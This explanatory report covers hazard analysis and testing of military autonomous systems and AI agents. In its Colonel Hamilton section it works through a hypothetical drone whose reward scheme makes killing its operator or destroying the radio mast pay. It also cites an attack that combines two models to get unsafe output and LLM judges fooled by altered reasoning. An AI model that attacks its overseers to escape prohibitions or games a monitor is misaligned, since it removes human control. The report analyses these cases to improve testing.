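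The third step takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four forms, and here they are for the flight software's command to descend:

| Form | Invented example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software orders no descent above the new zone, where the patrol is waiting | H-2 |
| Given | The software orders a descent over the old clearing while wounded soldiers are there | H-1 |
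| Too early, too late or out of order | The software orders a descent before the patrol has cleared the new zone | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The software continues the descent after a soldier runs underneath | H-1 |

The last form applies only to commands with a duration, so it would not apply to an instant command to release the load. Every entry needs a context, because a command that was always unsafe would not be in the design. The context must be the actual situation, not what the controller believes it to be. For example, "while wounded soldiers are there" is a valid context, but "when the software wrongly records the clearing as empty" is a cause and belongs in the next step.

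The fourth step asks why each unsafe command might occur, and also how a safe command might fail to take effect. The descent onto the wounded could happen in several ways:

- The operator corrects the position on a map, but the map program doesn't send changes to a drone in flight.
- The drone is due six minutes after the patrol's call. Headquarters takes four minutes to pass the message on, and the operator takes three to enter it.
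- The patrol moves the zone twice. The drone receives the second change before the first and follows whichever arrived last.
- The operator orders a return in time, but a hill blocks the signal.

The designers could deal with all four by having the drone descend only beside a working radio beacon that the patrol had placed. They would then have to repeat the analysis with the beacon included. For instance, a patrol in a hurry might leave the beacon in the old clearing, where it would guide the drone straight to the wounded. Requiring a soldier to press a button on the beacon in the last minute before landing would prevent that, but it would also give the patrol another task under fire. Designers can make such changes cheaply before the drone is built.

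### The American missile defence study

The Missile Defense Agency used STPA on a real weapon system much later in its development. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes the study. Pereira was the system's safety officer, and Lee and Howard worked for an engineering company. The system joined radars, ship-based sensors, command software and ground-based interceptor missiles, many of which had begun as separate programmes. Each had its own safety staff, but the connections between them created new risks.

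One hazard was an inadvertent launch. The analysts made a worksheet for each command, with blanks prompting them to consider the four forms. They then searched specifications and design documents and interviewed developers to find out whether each unsafe command was possible in the system as built. The published examples come from a fictional system similar to the real one.

The "fire enable" command makes a launch station ready to accept launch instructions. It can't launch a missile by itself, but it removes a barrier to launching one. The fire-control computer sends it when an operator enters "weapons free" and the system has at least one active track. Operators could turn on or off each of three rules for making a track inactive: no radar input for some time, the predicted impact time passing, or a confirmed interception. If an operator turned off all three, old tracks stayed active forever.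 An accidental "weapons free" would then enable firing with no threat in the sky. Only one of the eight possible combinations of settings has this effect, so trials with ordinary settings would never reveal it.

Another scenario involved tests with a simulated interceptor. The launch station reported whether it was connected to simulators or to live missiles, but the report took a moment to arrive. In that moment the computer could send a test command to a live station.

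In a third scenario from Leveson's later account, the computer identifies a threat and sends "fire enable", then finds that the object is friendly and sends "fire disable". The two commands travel on different channels, so if the first is delayed, they can arrive in reverse order and leave the station enabled. A fault could cause this delay, but so could the design, and the other two scenarios can also occur without a broken part.

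Pereira and colleagues write that the work has a clear end point, when analysts have examined every command. They don't give the number of analysts, the time it took, or how many dangerous scenarios they found in the real system. They report that managers used the results to decide which risks to accept and to plan remedies. Neither their paper nor Leveson's account mentions a delay to the system's deployment, although the findings are sometimes said to have caused one. Leveson writes only that the agency did the analysis in 2005, right before deployment and field tests. The study is evidence that the method can find plausible faults in a complicated weapon system, although it comes from people who carried out the work.

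### Starting from broken parts

Older methods begin at the other end. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's parts, the ways each can fail, and the consequences. For the resupply drone, three entries might be:

| Part | Way it fails | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | Stops | The drone falls | Fit more motors than it needs |
| Cargo hook | Sticks shut | The patrol gets no supplies | Add a manual release |
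| Satellite receiver | Loses its signal | The drone drifts | Add a second means of navigation |

Each entry is useful. For example, an engineer who knows how often motors stop can estimate how often the drone will fall. But even a table of every part would not include the moved landing zone, because all the parts are working when the drone reaches the old clearing.

Leveson describes an incident involving Navy aircraft that were transporting missiles. As instructed, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software, following its rules, fired a live missile from a better position.

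A diagram from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, separates unreliable systems from unsafe ones. A cargo hook that sticks while the drone is in its shed is unreliable but harms nobody, and the Navy's missile software was reliable but unsafe. FMEA covers both harmless and dangerous part failures, while STPA covers dangers whether or not a part fails.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, in much less time and for much less money. They developed or teach the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Finding more scenarios also does not necessarily mean fewer accidents, since someone still has to decide which ones justify a change.

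FMEA helps designers decide which failures to address first by attaching probabilities to them. Leveson rejects this for software and people, whose errors don't follow a stable random pattern as the failures of worn bearings do. STPA instead ranks scenarios by the losses they lead to. That is defensible when nobody knows the probabilities, but it gives a programme with a hundred fatal scenarios and money for ten changes little help in choosing which scenarios to address.

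STPA's diagrams also leave out most physical relationships, such as how close two objects are. The control structure of the Navy's drone boats would not show the towline that connected one of them to its support boat in California. An analyst would have to think of towing when listing the contexts in which starting the engine is unsafe.

### A person and an autonomous teammate

Larwood and colleagues concentrate on the points where a person and a machine exchange information. Their method treats both as going through a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, often at different speeds. It has five steps:

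1. Draw the activities and decisions of the person and the machine side by side.
2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each point.
4. Rewrite those failures in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list covers two aspects of an exchange. The first is whether people use the machine as its designers intended, or instead misuse it, abuse it or stop using it. The second is how the machine performs: how often its output is acceptable, whether its errors have a pattern, whether it gives the same output for the same input, whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, how it reports uncertainty, and how it behaves near its operating limits.

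Their invented example is an AI program that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. An aircraft asks to land unexpectedly, and the program makes an incomprehensible recommendation. They trace this failure forward to its consequences and back to its causes. A controller who sees it often may start to ignore the program, even when it is right, while another may accept recommendations without understanding them. Possible causes include unusual data near the edge of the envelope and a recommendation that keeps changing because of tiny changes in the data.

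Designers can sometimes stop an indicator from flickering by using two thresholds, but this can create a new hazard. Suppose the resupply drone shows a green light when its estimate that a landing zone is clear exceeds 50 per cent. Readings of 49, 51, 48 and 52 make the light change every time. If the light turns green only above 60 and goes out only below 40, it stays steady. However, it may then stay green while the estimate falls from 61 to 41, which is a poor rule when people could be underneath.

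Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring how operators accept recommendations. If an officer approves 500 targets in a row, the software may be excellent or the officer may have stopped checking, and a supervisor would want to know which. They report no trial of the method and do not present their list as exhaustive. The paper's main addition to STPA is a set of questions suited to programs that learn from data.

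### When users see the software too late

The people who will use a system can point out conditions that its designers have missed, if they are asked early enough. Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that American military accidents often start with software procurement in which users are consulted too late. Under the traditional "waterfall" model, the armed forces first set the requirements, then a contractor designs and writes the program, and users try it near the end.

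Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, describes three ways in which this leads to accidents: displays are confusing, nobody discovers how soldiers will really use the system, and when users find a danger, the design costs too much to change. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions were made at the concept stage.

He tests this idea against normal accident theory, in which accidents result from complexity and tight coupling, and high-reliability theory, in which they depend on the organisation operating the system. Two of his four cases are new. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. In 2021 the U.S. Air Force planned the evacuation of Kabul with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which continually revises programs with their users.

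| Case | Evidence of late or early user feedback | What the rival theories explain |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An engineer with combat experience wanted the display to show how fast aircraft climbed or descended, but it did not | The system may have given the airliner's track number to another aircraft, and operators had little experience under stress |
| Patriot, 2003 | Trials had shown that it could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected this | Radars close together produced false tracks, and crews were inexperienced |
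| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | The Navy did not consult its own specialists on human factors about the touch-screen controls | The steering system was needlessly complex, and the crew were tired and poorly trained |
| Kabul, 2021 | Developers and users fixed an overloaded planning program within 12 hours | Neither theory predicts success in a rushed and complicated operation |

The Vincennes example shows how a small omission matters. The display did not show rate of climb, so operators had to compare altitudes read at different times and do the subtraction themselves during a fight. The crew reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. Matt Jaffe, the engineer who had asked for the rate-of-climb display, recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting that lasted a few hours.

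Ding makes a good case that late feedback contributed to these accidents, but the cases can't show how much it raises the risk. Three of the four are accidents, and he does not count the waterfall projects that had no accident. The only success lasted 17 days and involved scheduling flights, not firing weapons. He accepts that every accident had several causes, and that users can't foresee every situation either. At Dhahran, for example, which he also cites, soldiers would probably have expected short runs too if they had been asked about running times during development.

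Ding's remedy is agile development, in which programmers release small working versions and revise them with users. Leveson calls it "nonsensical" to argue that engineers must build a system before they can know what to build, at least when lives depend on that system. She points to the space shuttle's software, for which NASA wrote detailed requirements before any code. Ding himself doubts that continuous releases suit nuclear command systems.

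One possible compromise between the two positions is to involve users before anyone writes code. Jaffe's complaint was about requirements, and a Navy crew could have spent a week with a paper drawing of the display at that stage. Users can also take part in an STPA then. Some problems, such as a touch screen that sailors brush by accident, may still be found only with a working model.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

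In 2023 a story spread widely online that a U.S. Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. It came from remarks by Colonel Tucker Hamilton. In *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, Demarest (2023) reported that a spokesperson said the Air Force had run no such simulation and that the story was a "hypothetical thought experiment".

Even an imagined case can expose a badly stated goal. Suppose a training program gives a drone 10 points for each missile launcher it destroys. The drone may attack any of 10 launchers unless its operator forbids it, and the operator forbids four of the attacks. The designers then add a 50-point penalty for killing the operator. Finally, they change the rule to require the operator's permission for each attack.

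| Behaviour | Original rules | With the penalty | With the penalty and fresh permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Destroys the operator's radio mast | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Under the original rules, the drone scores lowest when it obeys. The penalty removes one bad solution but leaves another that serves the same purpose. The permission rule works better because the drone needs explicit approval, so it gains nothing by cutting the link. However, this rule also makes the drone useless when an enemy jams the radio, so a designer might have chosen the original rule for that reason.

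The table shows which behaviour earns the most points, but it can't show that a real drone would find that behaviour. The drone would have to be able to attack the operator or the mast during training, and discover by trial and error that doing so earns points. A thought experiment provides no data on how often that happens. Engineers can use it to decide what to test in a real simulator, but only the simulator's results would be evidence about the drone.

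### Conditions that nobody lists

Leveson and Thomas say that their four forms of unsafe command are provably complete, but analysts cannot prove that they have listed every relevant context. A system with 20 commands gives $20 \times 4 = 80$ questions. If the analysts list 10 conditions that may or may not hold, such as darkness or a lost radio link, each question has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ contexts, which makes 81,920 combinations in all. If nobody listed "wounded soldiers in the old clearing" as a condition, none of those combinations includes it.

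Two teams working separately can estimate how much they have missed. If one finds $n_1$ scenarios, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one team lists 30 scenarios, the other lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40. The teams have found 36 different scenarios between them, so about four remain to be found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

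The formula assumes that the teams' oversights are independent. Engineers with the same training tend to think of the same scenarios and miss the same ones, which makes $m$ too large and the estimate too low. Two such teams could produce identical lists, and the formula would then put the number of missing scenarios at zero. A second team that includes a mechanic, a supply sergeant and a soldier who has waited for a delivery under fire is more likely to think of scenarios the first team missed.

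## What testing and field use can reveal

Analysts can examine only the conditions that somebody thought to list, but a trial can introduce others by accident. A real boat, for example, may have a towline and a tired crew even if the test plan mentions neither. No programme can run enough trials to cover every situation, so testers need to know how much they can conclude from a given number of runs.

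### Choosing which combinations to try

Suppose a team lists ten conditions, such as wind, light, load, radio quality and crew fatigue, and gives each four settings. There are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. At ten minutes a run, testing each combination once would take almost 20 years without a break.

Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of settings occur together in at least one run. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of settings, which makes 720 combinations. One run covers 45 of them, so the team needs at least $720/45 = 16$ runs. In practice, such plans take two or three dozen runs.

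A smaller example has three conditions with two settings each. Four runs out of a possible eight cover every pair:

| Run | Radio link | Light | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Day | Fresh |
| 2 | Good | Night | Tired |
| 3 | Jammed | Day | Tired |
| 4 | Jammed | Night | Fresh |

Under the plan, testers jam the link once by day and once at night, and once with each crew, but never with a tired crew at night.

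Pairwise plans work well when one or two settings are enough to trigger most faults, and less well when a fault needs three or more. The larger example has 7,680 combinations of three settings, and 30 runs can include at most 3,600 of them, or 47 per cent. For combinations of four settings, the most they can include is about 12 per cent. An operator had to turn off three separate rules before the American missile-defence system could enable firing with no threat in the sky.

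Testers also vary only the conditions listed in their plan. If running time isn't listed, they may start every run with a freshly booted computer, and no combination of the other settings will reveal a fault like the one at Dhahran.

### What a clean record supports

If a machine fails with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers usually look for the largest $p$ that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time:

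$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

According to the statistical rule of three, a machine with a failure rate above $3/n$ has less than a 5 per cent chance of completing $n$ test runs without a failure.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound, rule of three | Upper bound, exact |
|---|---|---|
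| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.746% |

Testing for rare errors requires very large trials. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. To show with 95% confidence that an improved Patriot makes this mistake less often, the Army would need about 60,000 flights without one, which is more than the coalition flew in 30 days of that war.

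One failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$. Engineers who repair the fault can't delete the failure and keep the successful runs, because those runs tested the old version.

The runs must also be independent. Suppose a team makes 20 runs a day for 20 days, and each day's weather and crew determine whether all 20 of that day's runs succeed or fail. The 400 runs then count as only 20 independent runs, and the bound rises from 0.75 per cent to about 14 per cent.

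### Failures that nobody has seen yet

Good and Turing's method, which can estimate how often new situations will appear in film clips, also works for failures. Suppose 400 runs produce several kinds of failure, at most one per run, and five kinds occur only once. Now set aside each run in turn and ask whether it showed a kind of failure that is absent from the other 399. That is true of exactly five runs, so the chance that the next run shows a new kind is roughly

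$$\frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{5}{400} = 1.25\%$$

Even if engineers repaired every known fault perfectly, about one run in 80 would still bring a surprise.

The same counts give a rough forecast of how many new kinds of failure to expect in another 400 runs. The forecast is the number of kinds seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. With five kinds seen once, three seen twice and one seen three times, it is $5 - 3 + 1 = 3$ new kinds. If there were no failures, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic, so the rule of three is the better guide.

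### When trials differ from use

Both estimates assume that the trials have the same mix of conditions as real missions. Suppose 400 runs without a failure consist of 380 with a good radio link and 20 under jamming. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.75 per cent for all the runs together, but about 14 per cent for the jammed runs alone. A machine that fails one jammed mission in ten would pass all 20 about 12 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of wartime missions are jammed, the overall failure rate could be above 8 per cent, more than ten times the bound from the trials.

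More runs of the same kind would not correct for this distribution shift. Another 1,000 failure-free runs with a good link would lower the overall bound to about 0.2 per cent but leave the figure for jamming unchanged.

### A simulated drone among bystanders

Simulators make it practical to run many tests under deliberately varied conditions. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a DARPA-funded method for testing whether an autonomous machine behaves ethically. A language model turns a written description of a mission into simulator settings, and other software produces variations. The researchers broke five Pentagon principles for AI, such as "reliable" and "governable", into 135 specific behaviours that a program can mark as passed or failed. In one example, a drone passes a vehicle-detection check if it detects the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show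 it.

Each behaviour has a table of factors that make it harder, rated on a scale up to 100. The difficulty of a run is the lowest of these ratings. In the researchers' example, a drone looks for vehicles from high up, five hours from solar noon, in light fog and lighter rain. The rain rates only 20, so the run counts as 20. This rule stops a developer from claiming a hard test because of one hard factor, but a run labelled easy may still contain a difficult condition.

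The method reports a score, which reflects the difficulty of the checks the machine passed, and a "confidence", which is the share of checks it passed. Either is misleading without the other. In the worked example, a machine that passes a check of difficulty 30 and another of difficulty 80 scores 30, with 100 per cent confidence. If it fails the easier check, the method drops that check and the score rises to 80, with 50 per cent confidence, so anyone who reads only the score will think the machine did better.

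Diller and colleagues tried the method on a simple program for a quadcopter that searches for military equipment, such as a mobile radar. They generated 215 simulated configurations at 12 levels of difficulty, varying the drone's direction of approach, the target's concealment, the number of civilians, and how close they were. The drone usually completed its mission and classified both civilians and enemy personnel well. But it often marked targets near civilians when it should have held back, even in easy configurations. The researchers conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

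The program could already recognise civilians, so better cameras would not have helped. The conditions listed for engaging a target are a confident detection, sightings from several angles and a consistent label from one image to the next. None of them concerns who is standing nearby, which may fully explain the problem. A trial that measured only mission success would have missed it.

The result comes from a single demonstration program, so it doesn't show how common the fault is in real drones. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that breaking principles into measurable behaviours takes experts a lot of work, and that a simulator can't test some things, such as whether a physical kill switch works.

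### Testing AI agents in a headquarters

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as databases and often keeping a memory. Most are now built around a language model. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which such agents will continuously scan intelligence and present options to commanders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to assess how much confidence in such systems they can justify.

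A sound case for using a system needs claims, evidence, and an argument that the evidence from trials applies to the system in service. The researchers find that agents mainly weaken this argument. For example, an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea may pass its own guesses from one watch to the next along with real observations. After a month, its behaviour may have changed while its version number has stayed the same, so nothing prompts a retest. The rule of three does not suit such an agent because it assumes repeated runs of an unchanging process.

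The researchers propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Gap the researchers admit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one stated role and setting | Scenarios drawn from a declared list of conditions, as for self-driving cars | War is harder to describe in advance than roads and weather |
| Testers can recognise an unsafe plan behind an acceptable answer | Review of each step the agent takes | Labelling steps is costly, and AI judges are unreliable |
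| A check blocks forbidden actions | Formal rules that software enforces before the agent acts | A goal in ordinary language is vaguer than a provable rule |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from chance | Repeated runs from an identical start, then monitoring | Average success can hide severe instability in particular cases |
| Testers can find the cause of a change | Logs, replays, and runs with altered memories | Logs reveal which memories the agent used, but not which one caused the change |
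| Corrections reach everything that depends on them in time | Trials of deleting and repairing stored information | Harm can build up before every copy changes |
| Evidence about single agents carries over to the group | The same scenarios with different arrangements of agents, and attacks on the whole group | Nobody has validated, for agents, the pairwise premise that only a few conditions interact |
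| Testers can observe the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages, with the effects measured | Standard ways of handing over authority are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a group's failure to its source | Faults planted where one agent hands work to another | Checks catch malformed messages but miss plausible false ones |
| Testers can detect new abilities or goals in the group | Monitoring for drift before and after fielding | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

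Some experimental evidence supports testing whole groups. In one experiment cited in the paper, two models each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of harmful requests on their own, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time. A headquarters is a different setting, but the experiment is a good reason not to approve a group after testing only its members. Measuring how a group performs is also hard. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

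Using another language model to judge an agent's steps would save labour. But changing the agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same can raise the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore consider these judges better suited to sorting cases for review than to certifying a system.

They do not assess whether people can supervise the agents, because that would require experiments on people. This is a large omission because the Pentagon envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, in targeting guidance it revised in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

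The ten claims are more a research agenda than a set of proven methods. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from how agents work and from public documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and did not test a fielded system. Many of the proposed remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command and control.

### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against opponents who adapt. The tests must include analysis of unanticipated behaviour, and the rules apply however the armed forces buy the weapon.

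| Stage | Main testing requirement |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | Senior officials verify that plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Before fielding | Senior officials verify the test results, the monitoring arrangements, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| After the initial operational test | The service collects data and tests changes to make sure that critical safety features still work |
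| When a change creates a new operating state | Testers examine the new state, and may have to test the whole system again |

The first two rows apply only to weapons that need senior review. An operating state describes what the system is doing, such as searching or tracking. States deserve special attention because the number of possible moves between them grows faster than the number of states. Five states allow $5 \times 4 = 20$ moves, and a sixth state adds ten more. One of those ten moves may be dangerous even if the new state itself is harmless.

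The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but doesn't specify a number of test runs or a maximum failure rate, leaving officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Scharre (2023) notes that the earlier version said "ensure", a stronger requirement. The new wording is more realistic, since no finite number of clean runs can ensure that a weapon is safe, but it means little until officials set the thresholds.

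The directive exempts unarmed vehicles, so it would not cover the K-MAX helicopter or the Army's driverless supply trucks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The testing rules still apply under a waiver, but senior officials do not check whether anyone followed them. Human Rights Watch calls the waiver a significant loophole and cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review.

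In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* suggests that the update could radically change the American approach. The memorandum also revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

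Other guidance covers parts of the problem. In April 2024 the Pentagon's AI office published a framework for testing AI after engineers integrate it with other systems. A newer instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, covers software that AI helps to write. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, programmers must treat such code as unverified and put it through the same review as other code or a similar one, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. These rules may catch coding errors, but they don't tell a test team how to test an AI-enabled weapon.

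### Who does the testing

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people who buy them. The office's jobs under the directive include approving operational test plans for major programmes and deciding what retesting a changed weapon needs.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. He wrote in a memo that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that such a small office might be unable to oversee critical programmes.

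The department's concern about duplication is reasonable, because each service has its own operational test agency. But those agencies belong to the services that want the weapons. A smaller central office can still read their reports, though it will have fewer people to attend trials or question the data.

New arrangements for autonomous systems may bring testing and fielding closer together. In September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a proposed robotics command its own operational test authority. Working close to users should help testers find practical problems early, but an organisation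 that has to get a system into service has a reason to interpret doubtful results favourably.

The project's leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military expands, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test, but the failures it reveals harm crews and bystanders, and the data may be as poor as the Army's data on its Patriots in 1991.

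### Bringing the surroundings into a trial

A trial can use ordinary crews instead of the developer's engineers, who know which warnings to ignore. The crews should have the usual training and work a normal roster, including nights. If a simulated missile appears every ten minutes, the crew has little time to get bored. If one appears each day, a month's trial yields only 30 events, and a crew that handles all of them correctly could still have a failure rate of almost 10 per cent. Testers therefore need fast trials to collect enough events and slow ones to check vigilance.

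Opponents in a test should be free to invent their own tactics, as the Marines were when they got past DARPA's robot, because a script contains only tricks its writer already knows. Since the opponents choose the conditions, the results don't give a failure rate. Testers learn more by recording how long the opponents needed, what they knew beforehand, and whether the same trick still works after a repair.

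Some faults appear only after a system has run for a long time. If testers had left a Patriot on for 24 hours before a simulated Scud attack, it would probably have lost the target. Tests for such faults need to run longer than anyone expects the system to run in service, without the restarts that crews make for other reasons.

The simplest way to degrade a radio link is to cut it completely. Testers can also delay messages, deliver them in the wrong order, or block only one kind. On a ship like the Gettysburg, they could disable the identification system without warning and measure how long the crew on watch takes to notice.

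A trial can include supply and repair if it starts when the unit opens the crate and ends when the machine is back in storage. The unit's own mechanics would use ordinary depot parts, and software updates would arrive by the normal route while somebody records how long they take. The trial would then include problems that a mission test can leave out, such as faulty catapults, cold batteries and boats under tow.

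Realistic trials are expensive, and the cause of a failure is hard to identify when everything varies at once. It therefore makes sense to look for simple faults in a simulator first and to use the field trial for conditions that nobody has modelled.

### Staged fielding

No test programme finds everything, so a cautious service gives a new system to a few units first and expands its use in stages. The rule of three provides a guide to how fast. After $n$ clean missions, the failure rate could still be about $3/n$. If the next stage has $k$ times as many missions, the average number of failures could be as high as

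$$kn \times \frac{3}{n} = 3k$$

A tenfold expansion could lead to about 30 failures, no matter how many missions without a failure came before it. That may be acceptable if a failure means a lost pallet of food, but if it could mean a strike on a school, each expansion needs to be much smaller, or a person must be able to stop the system before a failure causes harm.

The first units also need to operate in conditions like those later units will face. Six months of successful drone use in a desert is little evidence of how the drone would perform in a city. Richard and colleagues suggest setting conditions under which test evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty, so that an approval doesn't stay in force after the conditions that justified it have changed.

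### Reporting incidents

Field use provides far more runs than any test programme, but only if people report what goes wrong. Suppose crews report a share $r$ of all failures. A mission then produces a report with probability $pr$, so after $n$ missions without a report, the upper bound on the failure rate is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{nr}$$

If crews report every failure, 3,000 missions without a report give an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. If they report only one failure in ten, the bound is 1 per cent.

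Crews stop reporting faults they have got used to, as happened with the identification equipment on the Gettysburg. They may also not report faults because they fear blame. American civil aviation reduces that fear by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. An armed force could do something similar, but it would have to keep the reports secret because an enemy could learn its weapons' weaknesses from them.

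Near misses are especially valuable because they are more common than accidents. In 2003, Patriot radars locked on to friendly jets that then escaped, and each time the Army could have learned about the system's false alarms without losing an aircraft. An incident report should record the operating conditions, including the software version, the hours since start-up, the state of the communication links and how long the crew had been on duty. Israeli recordings of the Patriot were useful because they showed that the system became less accurate the longer it ran.

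### Retesting after an update

An update can repair one fault and create another, as the partial change to the Patriot's time conversion apparently did. After each change, testers usually rerun a set of old trials, including every trial the system has failed before. A computer can do most of this overnight, and the directive calls for automated tools whenever feasible. The old trials can miss new kinds of problems, so the team also needs new trials that test whatever the update changed.

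For systems that learn or keep a memory, Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the approved version. Engineers periodically give the copy and the system in service the same inputs and investigate any differences in their outputs. Someone still has to decide whether a difference is an improvement or a fault, and the comparison can't reveal errors that both versions share.

### When delay costs lives

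People also die while waiting for weapons that work. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after a Scud missile killed American soldiers there, and drones have killed others at bases in Jordan and Kuwait.

Hegseth applied this argument to counter-drone weapons in a memo of 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo in November.

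The argument is sound when further testing would reveal few new kinds of failure. Suppose a new weapon would save one life every two weeks, and testers make 40 runs a week. If the chance of a new kind of failure is 1.25 per cent per run, another week will reveal about half a new kind on average. If each kind would kill two people in service before anyone corrected it, the extra week of testing saves one life and the delay loses half a life, so testing should continue. Once the chance falls below about 0.6 per cent, further delay loses more lives than it saves. A commander will rarely know these numbers, and the calculation is harder when the people at risk from a fault are civilians who gain nothing from the weapon.

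Much of the delay also comes from steps other than testing. Under the memo, offices must speed up approvals for radio frequencies and network connections, and complete legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Those changes could save months without removing any trials. The riskier provision bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If a counter-drone gun passes its review on an empty range and a unit then installs it beside a civilian airport, reviewers will have to count the change of location as a material change in order to review the gun again.
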